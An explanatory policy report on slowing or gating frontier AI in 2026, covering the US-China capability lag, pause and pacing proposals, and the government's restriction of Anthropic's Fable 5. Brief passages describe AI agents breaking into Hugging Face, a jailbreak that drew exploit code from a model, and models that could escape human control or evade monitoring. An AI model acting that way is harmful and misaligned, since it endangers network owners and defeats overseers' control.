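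The result of this conversion depends on which models are compared, because companies release models at intervals and two models rarely have the same score. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 notes that comparing a model with the next weaker frontier model exaggerates the lag, while comparing it with the next stronger one understates it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. It came out more than eight months after GPT-5, which scored 150.0, but only five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each group of models and measure the distance between the lines.

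Epoch AI's estimate of four months depends heavily on how the gap is measured. Open models scored an average of eight points below closed ones, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models of late 2024. At that rate, eight points would take almost seven months. People can therefore argue that open models are close behind by citing the four months, or argue the opposite by citing the eight points.

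The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's V4 Pro looked only about two months behind on the tests the company reported. CAISI's set included tests that developers can't see in advance, and the results varied widely. V4 Pro scored 90% on a public science test, compared with 96% for GPT-5.5. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored only 44%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5.

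Gaps look smallest when people vote on which of two answers they prefer. Stanford HAI (2026) reports ratings from March 2026 of 1,503 for Anthropic's best model and 1,449 for Alibaba's. The usual formula for such ratings implies that voters would choose Anthropic's answer only about 58% of the time. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place on the same organisation's programming leaderboard, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Votes are a reasonable guide to which model customers will like, but a poor guide to abilities that ordinary users never ask for, such as running a long cyberattack.

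The evidence does not clearly show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI found that open-weight models were six to ten months behind on cyber tasks for most of 2025, so that gap had narrowed by mid-2026. But Edwards and Emberson (2026) report in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that open models' average lag on Epoch AI's index grew slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. CAISI's data suggest that China is falling further behind, while The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites an independent index on which the gap has stayed fairly steady. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 that the gap might grow to nine months because of tighter limits on rented chips and better defences against distillation. That is a projection, but the best Chinese model at the time scored only 47 on an index where Claude Fable 5.2 scored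 65.

Almost all these figures are measured from public release, which probably understates the American lead. ChinaTalk notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly, and suggests adding about two months to the lead to account for this.

ChinaTalk also estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. The estimate builds on the Institute for Progress's figure of 13 months for a 16-fold advantage in compute. Simple arithmetic shows where such a number can come from. If a leader has R times as much compute as a follower and both use the same methods, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

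lag = ln R / ln(g × h) years,

where h is the yearly growth in the follower's compute. If R is 16, g is 6 and the follower's compute doubles every year, the lag is about 13 months. But it is nine months if g is 20 and almost 19 months if g is 3. The 13 to 14 months is therefore much less certain than the lag of six to seven months that researchers have observed. Nobody has seen how quickly Chinese laboratories would progress without American models to learn from.

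Even so, the estimate suggests that Chinese laboratories' ability to follow cuts the American lead to roughly half of what it would otherwise be. This weakens the argument that the frontier will advance at the same speed whatever American companies do. Followers can reproduce a capability cheaply partly because someone else has already paid to discover it.

### Old capabilities for many, new ones for a few

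Pilz and colleagues agree that capabilities spread, but they think controlling the largest developers still has some use. They distinguish two results of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given capability costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a more capable model each year. Because the performance effect also helps the largest owners of compute, they usually reach new capabilities first.

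Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train with today's methods, and better methods cut the compute needed sixfold each year. A company that can spend 10^27 FLOP on a training run can have the capability now. A company limited to 10^25 has to wait about 15 months, and one limited to 10^24 about two and a half years. By then, methods have improved 100-fold, so the largest company can train a model that would take 10^29 FLOP today, and the smallest is still a factor of 1,000 behind it.

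The largest developers are also increasing their budgets. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Pilz and colleagues write that leading companies also employ many of the best researchers and can keep some of their methods secret, which widens the gap further.

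Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of a few large developers can address the most severe risks, at least for a time, because those developers will probably reach dangerous capabilities first. Governments would learn of a danger before it spread and could use that time to prepare. The argument is weaker if a large developer publishes its model's weights or has them stolen, since smaller developers then get the new capability without paying for the training.

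A leader's advantage also matters less where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a better one is of little use and a small company can match the leader. Some harmful uses may be similar. Once a model writes phishing emails as convincing as a real colleague's, a criminal has little reason to want a better one.

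### Dangers at a fixed level and dangers at the frontier

The strength of the argument from diffusion depends on what makes a capability dangerous. Some capabilities would be harmful at a fixed level, however much the best models improve. If a model could guide an amateur through making a deadly pathogen, an equally capable model would still be dangerous five years later, because people's bodies would be no more resistant to the disease. Stronger models might help develop vaccines or detect outbreaks, but Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may greatly favour attackers even when defenders have better AI.

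For such a capability, a limit on training compute delays the danger without removing it. If the capability takes C0 FLOP today and a government enforces a cap of L FLOP per training run, developers can reach it within the cap after ln(C0/L) / ln g years. With C0 at 10^26 and L at 10^25, that is about two years if g is 3, 15 months if g is 6 and nine months if g is 20. The delay could be longer if the cap also slowed research into better methods, since that research uses compute too. To keep the capability out of reach, the government would have to lower the cap every year until it covered ordinary data centres and eventually small groups of servers.

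The harm from hacking ability depends on who has it first. A model that can find a flaw in a program helps an attacker only until the flaw is repaired. If defenders get the same ability six months earlier and repair the flaw, the model does less harm when criminals obtain it. AISI therefore treats the time open-weight models take to catch up as time for defenders to prepare. But many organisations are slow to install repairs, so an old capability can still endanger a hospital with outdated equipment. AISI also cautions that past lags do not show how soon open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought in April 2026.

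Other dangers depend mainly on a lead in capability. A government that used AI to plan military operations might gain a decisive advantage only while its rivals had nothing comparable. A model trying to escape human control might succeed if it was the most capable system, but fail a few years later when stronger and more trustworthy models were monitoring it. The access effect matters less for these dangers, because government oversight of the handful of developers at the frontier would cover the systems most likely to cause harm, even if others could build the same models later.

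This reasoning assumes that someone has built a trustworthy stronger model by the time the dangerous one spreads. Pilz and colleagues consider the possibility that models above some level of performance will be inherently uncontrollable. If so, loss of control is also a danger at a fixed level, and each new developer to reach it would create the same risk. Limits on today's largest developers would postpone the danger, but preventing it would require limiting ever smaller training runs or finding a way to make such models safe.

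## Limits on the pace of development, and pauses

Pacing slows the growth of frontier capabilities, and a pause stops it for a time. Both leave existing models in use. They aim to give developers time to make new models safer and everyone else time to prepare. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberate pacing. They wrote that the world lacked these tools and that society might need the option to slow down, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

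In September Amodei went further and called for an immediate slowdown. He argued that AI had started to speed up the development of its own successors, and that the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face pointed to worse attacks ahead. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could seize computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce such dangers if developers spent it on making models reliably do what people intend. He proposed having evaluators work inside each company, having companies in democratic countries agree on limits with their governments' help, and trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian states.

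### Why nobody wants to slow down first

If a developer slows down alone, its rivals can use every week of delay to release better models and win over its customers, investors and researchers, as Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. OpenAI paused its biggest training run in 2026 to tighten security and run more safety tests, but resumed it after a few weeks. Its safety framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

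Companies could agree to slow down together, but competition law may prevent this. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* suggests that US antitrust law might treat a joint slowdown as collusion to restrict production. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. A law that slowed every company at once would avoid the problem, but only within one country.

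No government can pass a law limiting or pausing AI development for the rest of the world. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes two leading AI powers that both do better if both hold back. But a country that holds back alone is exposed, and each has a reason to advance in secret. UC Berkeley professors Eichengreen (economics), Fithian (statistics) and Holliday (philosophy) reply in *Mint* that the two countries would face this choice repeatedly, so a country that cheats gains once but may lose the benefits of cooperation for years.

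That deters cheating only if inspectors are likely enough to catch it. Suppose a country gains G from a secret advance that succeeds, and loses L if inspectors discover it and the agreement collapses. Cheating does not pay as long as the probability of detection, p, meets this condition:

p > G / (G + L)

If cheating undetected is worth five times what a country loses by being caught, inspectors have to catch a cheater at least 83% of the time to deter it. If it is worth 100 times as much, they have to catch a cheater at least 99% of the time. Anyone who expects superintelligence to give its owner decisive power over other countries should therefore want nearly perfect verification. *Agreements Have a Clock* similarly finds that an agreement between equally capable countries holds only if a cheater would need a long lead to gain a decisive advantage. Fear of the technology makes cheating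 easier to deter, because a government that expects to lose control of a superintelligent system has little to gain by building one in secret.

### Chips that cannot train new models

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed the "hardwired pause", which would limit the hardware itself. Fithian and Holliday, two of the researchers, explained to Nautilus how it would work:

1. Governments stop the production of chips that can train frontier models.
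2. Factories make inference-only chips instead. These restrict operations that training requires, and some would have the weights of an approved model built into their circuits.
3. Governments find and register the existing training chips, and inspectors check that their owners use them only for permitted work.
4. Owners retire the old chips as the new ones arrive.

Scientists could still use training chips for declared research at internationally governed sites. Chips built for a single model already exist, but few customers want them because a better model soon comes out, so a pause would make them a better investment. Theft and smuggling would also be less worrying, since Krueger, another of the researchers, points out that nobody could use a stolen inference-only chip to advance the frontier.

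The few countries that host the chip supply chain would police production. To find existing chips, officials could start with sales and tax records, because a business that buys $10 million of computers has a strong reason to declare them. Krueger says governments could locate more than 99.9% of existing chips. The world had the equivalent of about 15 million H100s in January 2026, so the missing 0.1% would be about 15,000. According to Fithian, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips, probably over four to six months. If one group held all the missing chips and they were equally fast, a run of that size would take roughly two to three years.

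The 99.9% figure depends on a good deal of cooperation, though. Smuggled chips in China make up roughly 3% of the world's AI compute, about 30 times the 0.1% that Krueger allows for. These chips will not appear in tax records, but the Chinese government could probably find most of them if it wanted a pause to work.

Efficiency gains are a bigger threat to a long pause. The arithmetic is the same as for a cap on training runs. If a forbidden run takes N chips today and inspectors can reliably detect any group of at least M chips, the pause is secure for about ln(N/M) / ln g years. Suppose N is 100,000 and M is 1,000:

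| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Years until the run is too small to detect |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 4.2 |
| 1.5 | 11.4 |

On these assumptions, a pause would last ten years only if it held g below about 1.6, far less than the central estimate of 6 for recent years. It could, because developers achieved the recent gains by running enormous numbers of experiments, which a pause would also stop. But nobody knows how far progress would slow. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday give the same caveat for their estimate of a decade or more.

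Research that continues in secret would keep g higher. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how inspectors could check that chips in declared data centres run existing models and do no large-scale training, and review the code of any training they allow. These checks work only on chips that inspectors know about, and research on new methods needs fewer chips than a frontier training run. Inspectors could also scan users' requests to AI models for signs of forbidden research. That would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant data centres, and it would mean monitoring an enormous number of private conversations. Secret research would still need a large training run to produce a new frontier model, so the limit on chips would delay the result.

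The hardwired pause has one clear advantage over an agreement that only forbids large training runs, which is that it prevents most growth in compute by ending the production of training chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that if chip production continues during a pause, compute keeps growing even when everyone complies. Suppose a country would need 12 months to catch up with the frozen frontier when the pause begins. If its compute doubles every year and the amount of work stays the same, two years later it would need only three months. Its rival would then have much less time to notice and respond.

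### A cap on compute for capabilities research

A government could instead let companies keep their chips and limit what they do with them. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job its chips run, including who ran it, on which model and with what data. Classifiers and staff would sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Capabilities work includes experimenting on algorithms, producing training data, training stronger models and running any internal inference that supports these. About every two weeks the company would publish each category's share of compute, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects it had not classed as capabilities work. An outside auditor would verify the figures.

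In Dean and Larsen's example, a company without pacing spends 66% of its compute on capabilities research and about a fifth on serving customers. With pacing, those shares become 20% and 51%. The company's research slows, but it can sell more of what it already has, so this limit costs it less than leaving chips idle would. An analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis made a similar point about a pause in training, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). He expected no "material slowdown" in the companies' growth, because current models could keep serving customers.

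Auditing is the weak point. Dean and Larsen consider their basic procedure too fragile once companies have a strong reason to game it, but they estimate that further checks could limit the error to about 6% even then. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reports 20% for capabilities research might be using 26%, nearly a third more than it declares but still far below 66%. How to classify research is harder to settle, because much safety research also makes models more capable. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, and admit that the line is hard to define. They also want companies to publish the figures in documents such as financial disclosures, where a false statement carries legal liability.

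A fixed percentage also becomes less restrictive as a company grows. Cutting the share from 66% to 20% reduces capabilities compute by a factor of 3.3. OpenAI's spending on compute has been growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, so either company would return to its original amount in about a year. From then on it would be roughly a year behind where it would otherwise have been, but progressing as fast as before. A regulator who wanted a longer delay would have to keep lowering the cap.

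In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest a way to avoid some disputes about how to classify work. For example, companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions, leaving at most 5% for everything else. A company could label capabilities work as safety research, but its competitors would get the results for free, and so would foreign developers. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could impose some form of pacing on American companies now, with little preparation. The simplest version would be a temporary halt in which companies used all their compute to serve customers.

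Fist and colleagues also favour shifting compute and staff away from the riskiest research, but only after automated AI research passes thresholds at which severe risks become likely. They want governments to define those thresholds and develop verification technology in advance.

### A wait before each model helps build the next

Amodei's preferred speed limit applies to recursive self-improvement. A developer that finishes a frontier model would have to wait before using it to make later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days and Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry. Earlier in November, the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

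Suppose a company completes a frontier model every four months and must wait before using each one in its research. If it made no progress while it waited, a 14-day wait would add about 12% to each cycle, and a 90-day wait would add 75%. The real effect would be much smaller, because the company could keep using its previous model. A wait mainly stops a sudden jump in ability from contributing immediately to the next one, and gives researchers time to study the new model first. Lifland and colleagues suggest about nine months, which would force this company to use models two or three generations old in its research. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks even 60 to 90 days would allow a dramatic acceleration, Common Dreams reports.

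At present Anthropic judges its own compliance. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot check the wait, and that the company itself decides what counts as alignment and security work, which is exempt. Amodei wants evaluators to have access like an employee's, and Anthropic agreed to an independent assessment by METR in October. But the commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that AI companies have not given quite that level of access, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. The logs that Dean and Larsen propose would also help outsiders check compliance, since they record which model each research job used.

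Anthropic has also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Amodei says the delay freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. This is some evidence that a company can use even a short delay well, though the count is Anthropic's own and doesn't show how serious the issues were. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's October share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and that the company released new products in the meantime. A false prospectus can bring legal penalties, so the delay is probably real, but nobody outside the company can verify the original date.

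The waiting period is one of five principles that Amodei proposed for federal law in November. The others are risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance capabilities. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue, according to Common Dreams, that decisions about individual models are bound to fail because nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers. They worry that companies would continue as before, but with official approval. That is a serious objection to safety thresholds but a less serious one to a fixed wait, which applies regardless of test results.

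### A permanent ban on superintelligence

The Sanders-Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal rules are in place. Replying to Amodei's call for a slower pace, Sanders said that someone racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes, not just ease off the accelerator.

A new federal agency would enforce the ban and would have to recognise superintelligence before a company finished building it. Developers learn what a model can do mainly by testing it. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier even now. The bill partly addresses this by also banning systems with certain "precursor" traits. That gives the agency some margin for error, but *Reason* magazine argues that the ban would criminalise AI that already exists. The pause on advanced development would be easier to enforce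 than the ban, because officials could apply it to training runs and data centres without first deciding what counts as superintelligence.

The bill has not become law. Krueger points to polls in which most Americans support a pause, and to Democrats such as Representative Yassamin Ansari who want one to be a top priority for the new Congress in 2027. Casar has called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for that Congress, according to Reason. Any such law would apply to companies operating in the United States but not to developers in China.

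### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Neither government has agreed to slow AI development. President Trump dismissed the risks two days after Amodei's September essay. He said that US law already bans companies from creating dangerous technologies and punishes them for harm, and that the country has to stay ahead of China.

On September 29 Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use instead of AI. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the companies promised four layers of oversight:

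- internal controls on their models' capabilities and behaviour, including controls against unintended hacking;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

The accord is not legally enforceable, and the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no limit on training, compute or speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The outside auditors could still help limit the pace of development, because the text leaves room for a later law that would give them limits to enforce.

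Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had concluded a summit in Washington four days earlier. They agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the American one uses "SI" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Neither government has explained what counts as an incident, how the channel will work or which agency will use it, according to the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô's *Mỹ - Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. Such a channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack by the other, but it does not oblige either country to train fewer models.

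Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi, by contrast, said AI development must always stay under human control. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not slow down, because that would weaken its advantage over China.

Chinese official language on AI risk became stronger in November. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay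 makes Chinese interest in an agreement more plausible, but it does not commit Beijing to any limit on its own companies. China also has a reason to favour an agreement that slows the leader in AI development.

The terms would be difficult even if both governments wanted a deal. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. A freeze at today's levels would do that. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development, so that a mutual slowdown becomes the better option for Beijing. Chip export controls offer some support for this view, because they have reduced China's compute and could be tightened. But China responded to earlier controls by favouring its own chipmakers, and if it came to see every American offer as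 a way to stay ahead, it might trust inspections less.

### If only the United States slowed down

Critics of a pause often assume that China would continue at the same speed and take the lead. Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* compares an American slowdown to unilateral disarmament by a country already under cyberattack. ChinaTalk is more optimistic, arguing that Chinese companies stay within six to seven months of the frontier partly by following American ones, so they would have less to learn from if American progress slowed.

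ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. In one, the government restricts compute or the use of AI to automate research, and the United States would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it. In the other, companies hold new models for longer before release but keep developing at full speed, so the frontier doesn't slow. If China gains about six months by following American companies, an extra six months of secrecy could take away most of that benefit, and the real gap between the two countries would stay about the same or widen.

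Dean and Larsen's example gives a rough idea of how much restricting research would shorten the American lead. If American companies cut capabilities compute by a factor of 3.3 and Chinese companies changed nothing, a 16-fold American advantage would shrink to about fivefold. At a little over three months of lead for each doubling, the lead from compute alone would fall from 13 months to seven or eight. If Chinese companies could still make up half of that by following American companies, the observed lead would be about four months, and would stay there as long as compute in both countries grew at the same rate.

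This calculation probably understates the loss if AI is now speeding up AI research, because a leader that holds back also gives up some compounding gains. The loss could be smaller if the United States tightened chip controls at the same time, which Amodei favors, as do Lifland and colleagues. Lifland and colleagues add that if American companies slowed down, the algorithms and models that spies could steal from them would be less valuable.

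If the United States halted development completely, Chinese companies could keep learning from American models until they caught up, perhaps in little more than half a year at the recent pace. After that they would have to advance without better models to learn from, and with much less compute than American companies have. Holliday thinks the United States could pause alone for a while, and that this might encourage China to consider joining. He and Fithian do not count on that for a ten-year pause, which they studied only on the assumption that both countries want one.

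### Whether a slower pace would protect today's leaders

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic and OpenAI are now large enough to encourage and shape regulation, and could use it to prevent competition. The Tribune suspects that Amodei's plan would pre-empt stricter government rules, and objects to an industry-run body deciding how much risk society should accept. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agrees with much of Amodei's November essay but points out that the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted, an industry draft from October, would have overridden certain state AI laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. As thezvi notes, Amodei's essay instead says that federal law should mainly set a minimum and let states go further.

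A ban on training better models can protect the companies that already have the best ones from new challengers, even if those companies didn't ask for it. Chips that run only approved models would strengthen these companies' position further, since a newcomer would need official approval as well as customers. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday accept that developers could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stop them from exploiting their market power.

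The effect on competition depends heavily on how the limit is designed. A cap on capabilities research that applied only to the largest developers would let smaller companies catch up, which is the opposite of what Luria fears, but it would stop working as a safety measure once those companies reached the same capabilities. A ban on all training above a fixed level would do most to protect the leaders.

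### Amodei's objections to a full pause

Amodei rejects a full pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was not possible.

thezvi points out that the objection about authoritarian states seems to assume that the United States, or Anthropic, would pause while China continued. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday instead propose a pause that both countries join, with each able to verify that the other complies. They consider this feasible because chips have few suppliers and a frontier training run is hard to hide, but they do not claim that the two governments have the patience to sustain it. Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest part, but that cyberattacks that crippled important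 infrastructure could change politicians' minds quickly. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined.

The Free Beacon doubts that a treaty would hold. There were five recognised nuclear states when countries ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and four more countries have since acquired the bomb. It argues that American protection did more than the treaty to persuade allies not to acquire nuclear weapons, and that the United States cannot offer a similar guarantee against cyberattacks. Eichengreen and his colleagues see nuclear history as a reason to try an agreement, but their pause would have to work better than nonproliferation has. The world has so far avoided nuclear war even with nine nuclear states, whereas a single developer that secretly built an uncontrollable AI system could defeat the purpose of the pause.

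Amodei's other two objections would apply even to a pause that everyone obeyed. Rodriguez thinks people are far from making full use of existing models, which could still transform science and medicine, so those fields would keep progressing during a pause, but advances that require better models would be delayed. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and a ten-year pause could put many other families in the same position. Amodei thinks one or two extra years would remove much of the danger. If he is right, the remaining eight or nine years of a fixed ten-year pause would be hard to justify. If developers still could not control their models after two years, ending the pause then would be the greater risk.

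## Government control over the release of models

A government that does not control training can still use a release gate, a checkpoint at which it decides whether, when and to whom a developer may offer a finished model. The US government first used one in the summer of 2026, when it restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI without a law designed for the purpose.

### How a release gate works

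The developer first gives the finished model to evaluators, who test whether it can do dangerous things, such as breaking into a network, and whether users can get around its safeguards. An authority then allows the release, refuses it or sets conditions, such as stronger filters or limits on which customers can use the model. Access may also come in stages, starting with a few organisations that use the model to repair their own systems. If something goes wrong later, the authority can withdraw its permission, but this works only while the developer controls the machines the model runs on.

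American officials were already testing models before the summer. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the three companies agreed in the spring to give CAISI early access to their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done since 2024. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. But the agreements were voluntary, and the centre had no permanent legal standing.

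In June 2026 Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should also have the power to block the release of a model. He compared frontier models to aircraft, cars and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release only because of these risks, and the law would guard against political favouritism. The testers could work for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

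The comparison with aircraft works well for recalls, since a company can switch off a hosted model much as a regulator can ground a type of aircraft. It works less well for testing, because engineers know roughly what forces a wing will meet, while users can ask a model for anything, and some will work hard to find ways around its safeguards, known as jailbreaks. Anthropic says that probably no developer can prevent all jailbreaks, so a release authority has to decide how serious one must be to justify blocking a model. In June 2026 the US government had no published standard for this.

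### The restrictions of summer 2026

*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House postponed a draft executive order on AI in late May and that Trump signed a nearly identical one on June 2. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the framework would cover. Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the company and the government would choose together. Because the partners would get access after the government, the public might wait much longer than 30 days. The order expressly does not authorise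 mandatory licensing.

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for general use, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both versions to all foreign nationals, wherever they were. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

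*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The two sides gave different accounts of the cause. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak that could help make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that researchers at Amazon got Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, every model it tried could produce the same code, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

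Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result. But the government lifted the order after 18 days in return for an improved classifier and promises of closer cooperation, which suggests that officials also concluded that the danger was limited. They may just as well have decided that the ban was doing too much damage. Rozenshtein notes that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry.

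Anthropic also objected that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, almost no company could release a new model. Even if each of 500 skilled testers, working independently, had only a 1% chance of finding a minor jailbreak, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on added ability.

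Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic executives, including co-founder Tom Brown, met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to negotiate over the restrictions. On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reconsider the matter.

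On June 26, at the administration's request, OpenAI offered its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to customers the government had approved. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the company submitted names and officials gave feedback. The Stack cites a Bloomberg report that 20 partners got access. In OpenAI's tests, Sol had found possible starting points for attacks on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but had not produced a working attack. OpenAI said it did not want such approvals to become the "long-term default". It began the general release on July 9, after the administration gave its approval, according to Quartz (2026).

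Agencies finished the voluntary framework in early August, but the White House decided to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on October 13. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) notes that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether companies that joined could still share models with foreign governments.

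### What the government could reach

The events of the summer showed that the US government has a great deal of power over a few domestic companies. It sent one letter, and within hours hundreds of millions of people lost access to a model. It then needed only a request to get OpenAI to comply. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the request was enough because the letter had just shown every developer what could happen to one that refused. OpenAI said instead that a limited preview was the surest way to a wide release within weeks. Either way, this kind of control is feasible for models that American companies run on their own or rented servers.

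The government had no such power over foreign developers. The order did not cover Kimi K2.7, which could reproduce the finding that led to the ban. The Economist made a broader version of this point in an editorial that Mint republished. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 already matches the best of the previous American generation. Washington could ban such models and punish foreigners who use them, but China's home market would keep their developers in business. A ban would also hurt the many American companies and researchers who rely on these models.

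The settlement over Fable also doesn't provide a template for open-weight models. The government accepted a release that depended on classifiers, but anyone who has a model's weights can run it without them. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects security officials to conclude that no safeguard on an open-weight model is good enough.

The restrictions also did little about internal deployment. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the two models but let its American employees keep using them. Rozenshtein points out that this could have made matters worse by excluding researchers needed to fix the problem. Controls on release also cannot prevent accidents during testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

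Restricting the release of a model may also make future restrictions less effective. CEPA argues that the June ban hurt people defending computer networks and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. The Economist advises other countries to make sure their businesses can switch quickly to non-American models in non-American data centres. If many of them do, the next American order will affect fewer users, and more people will depend on models that no American authority has tested.

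### Holding a model back for too long

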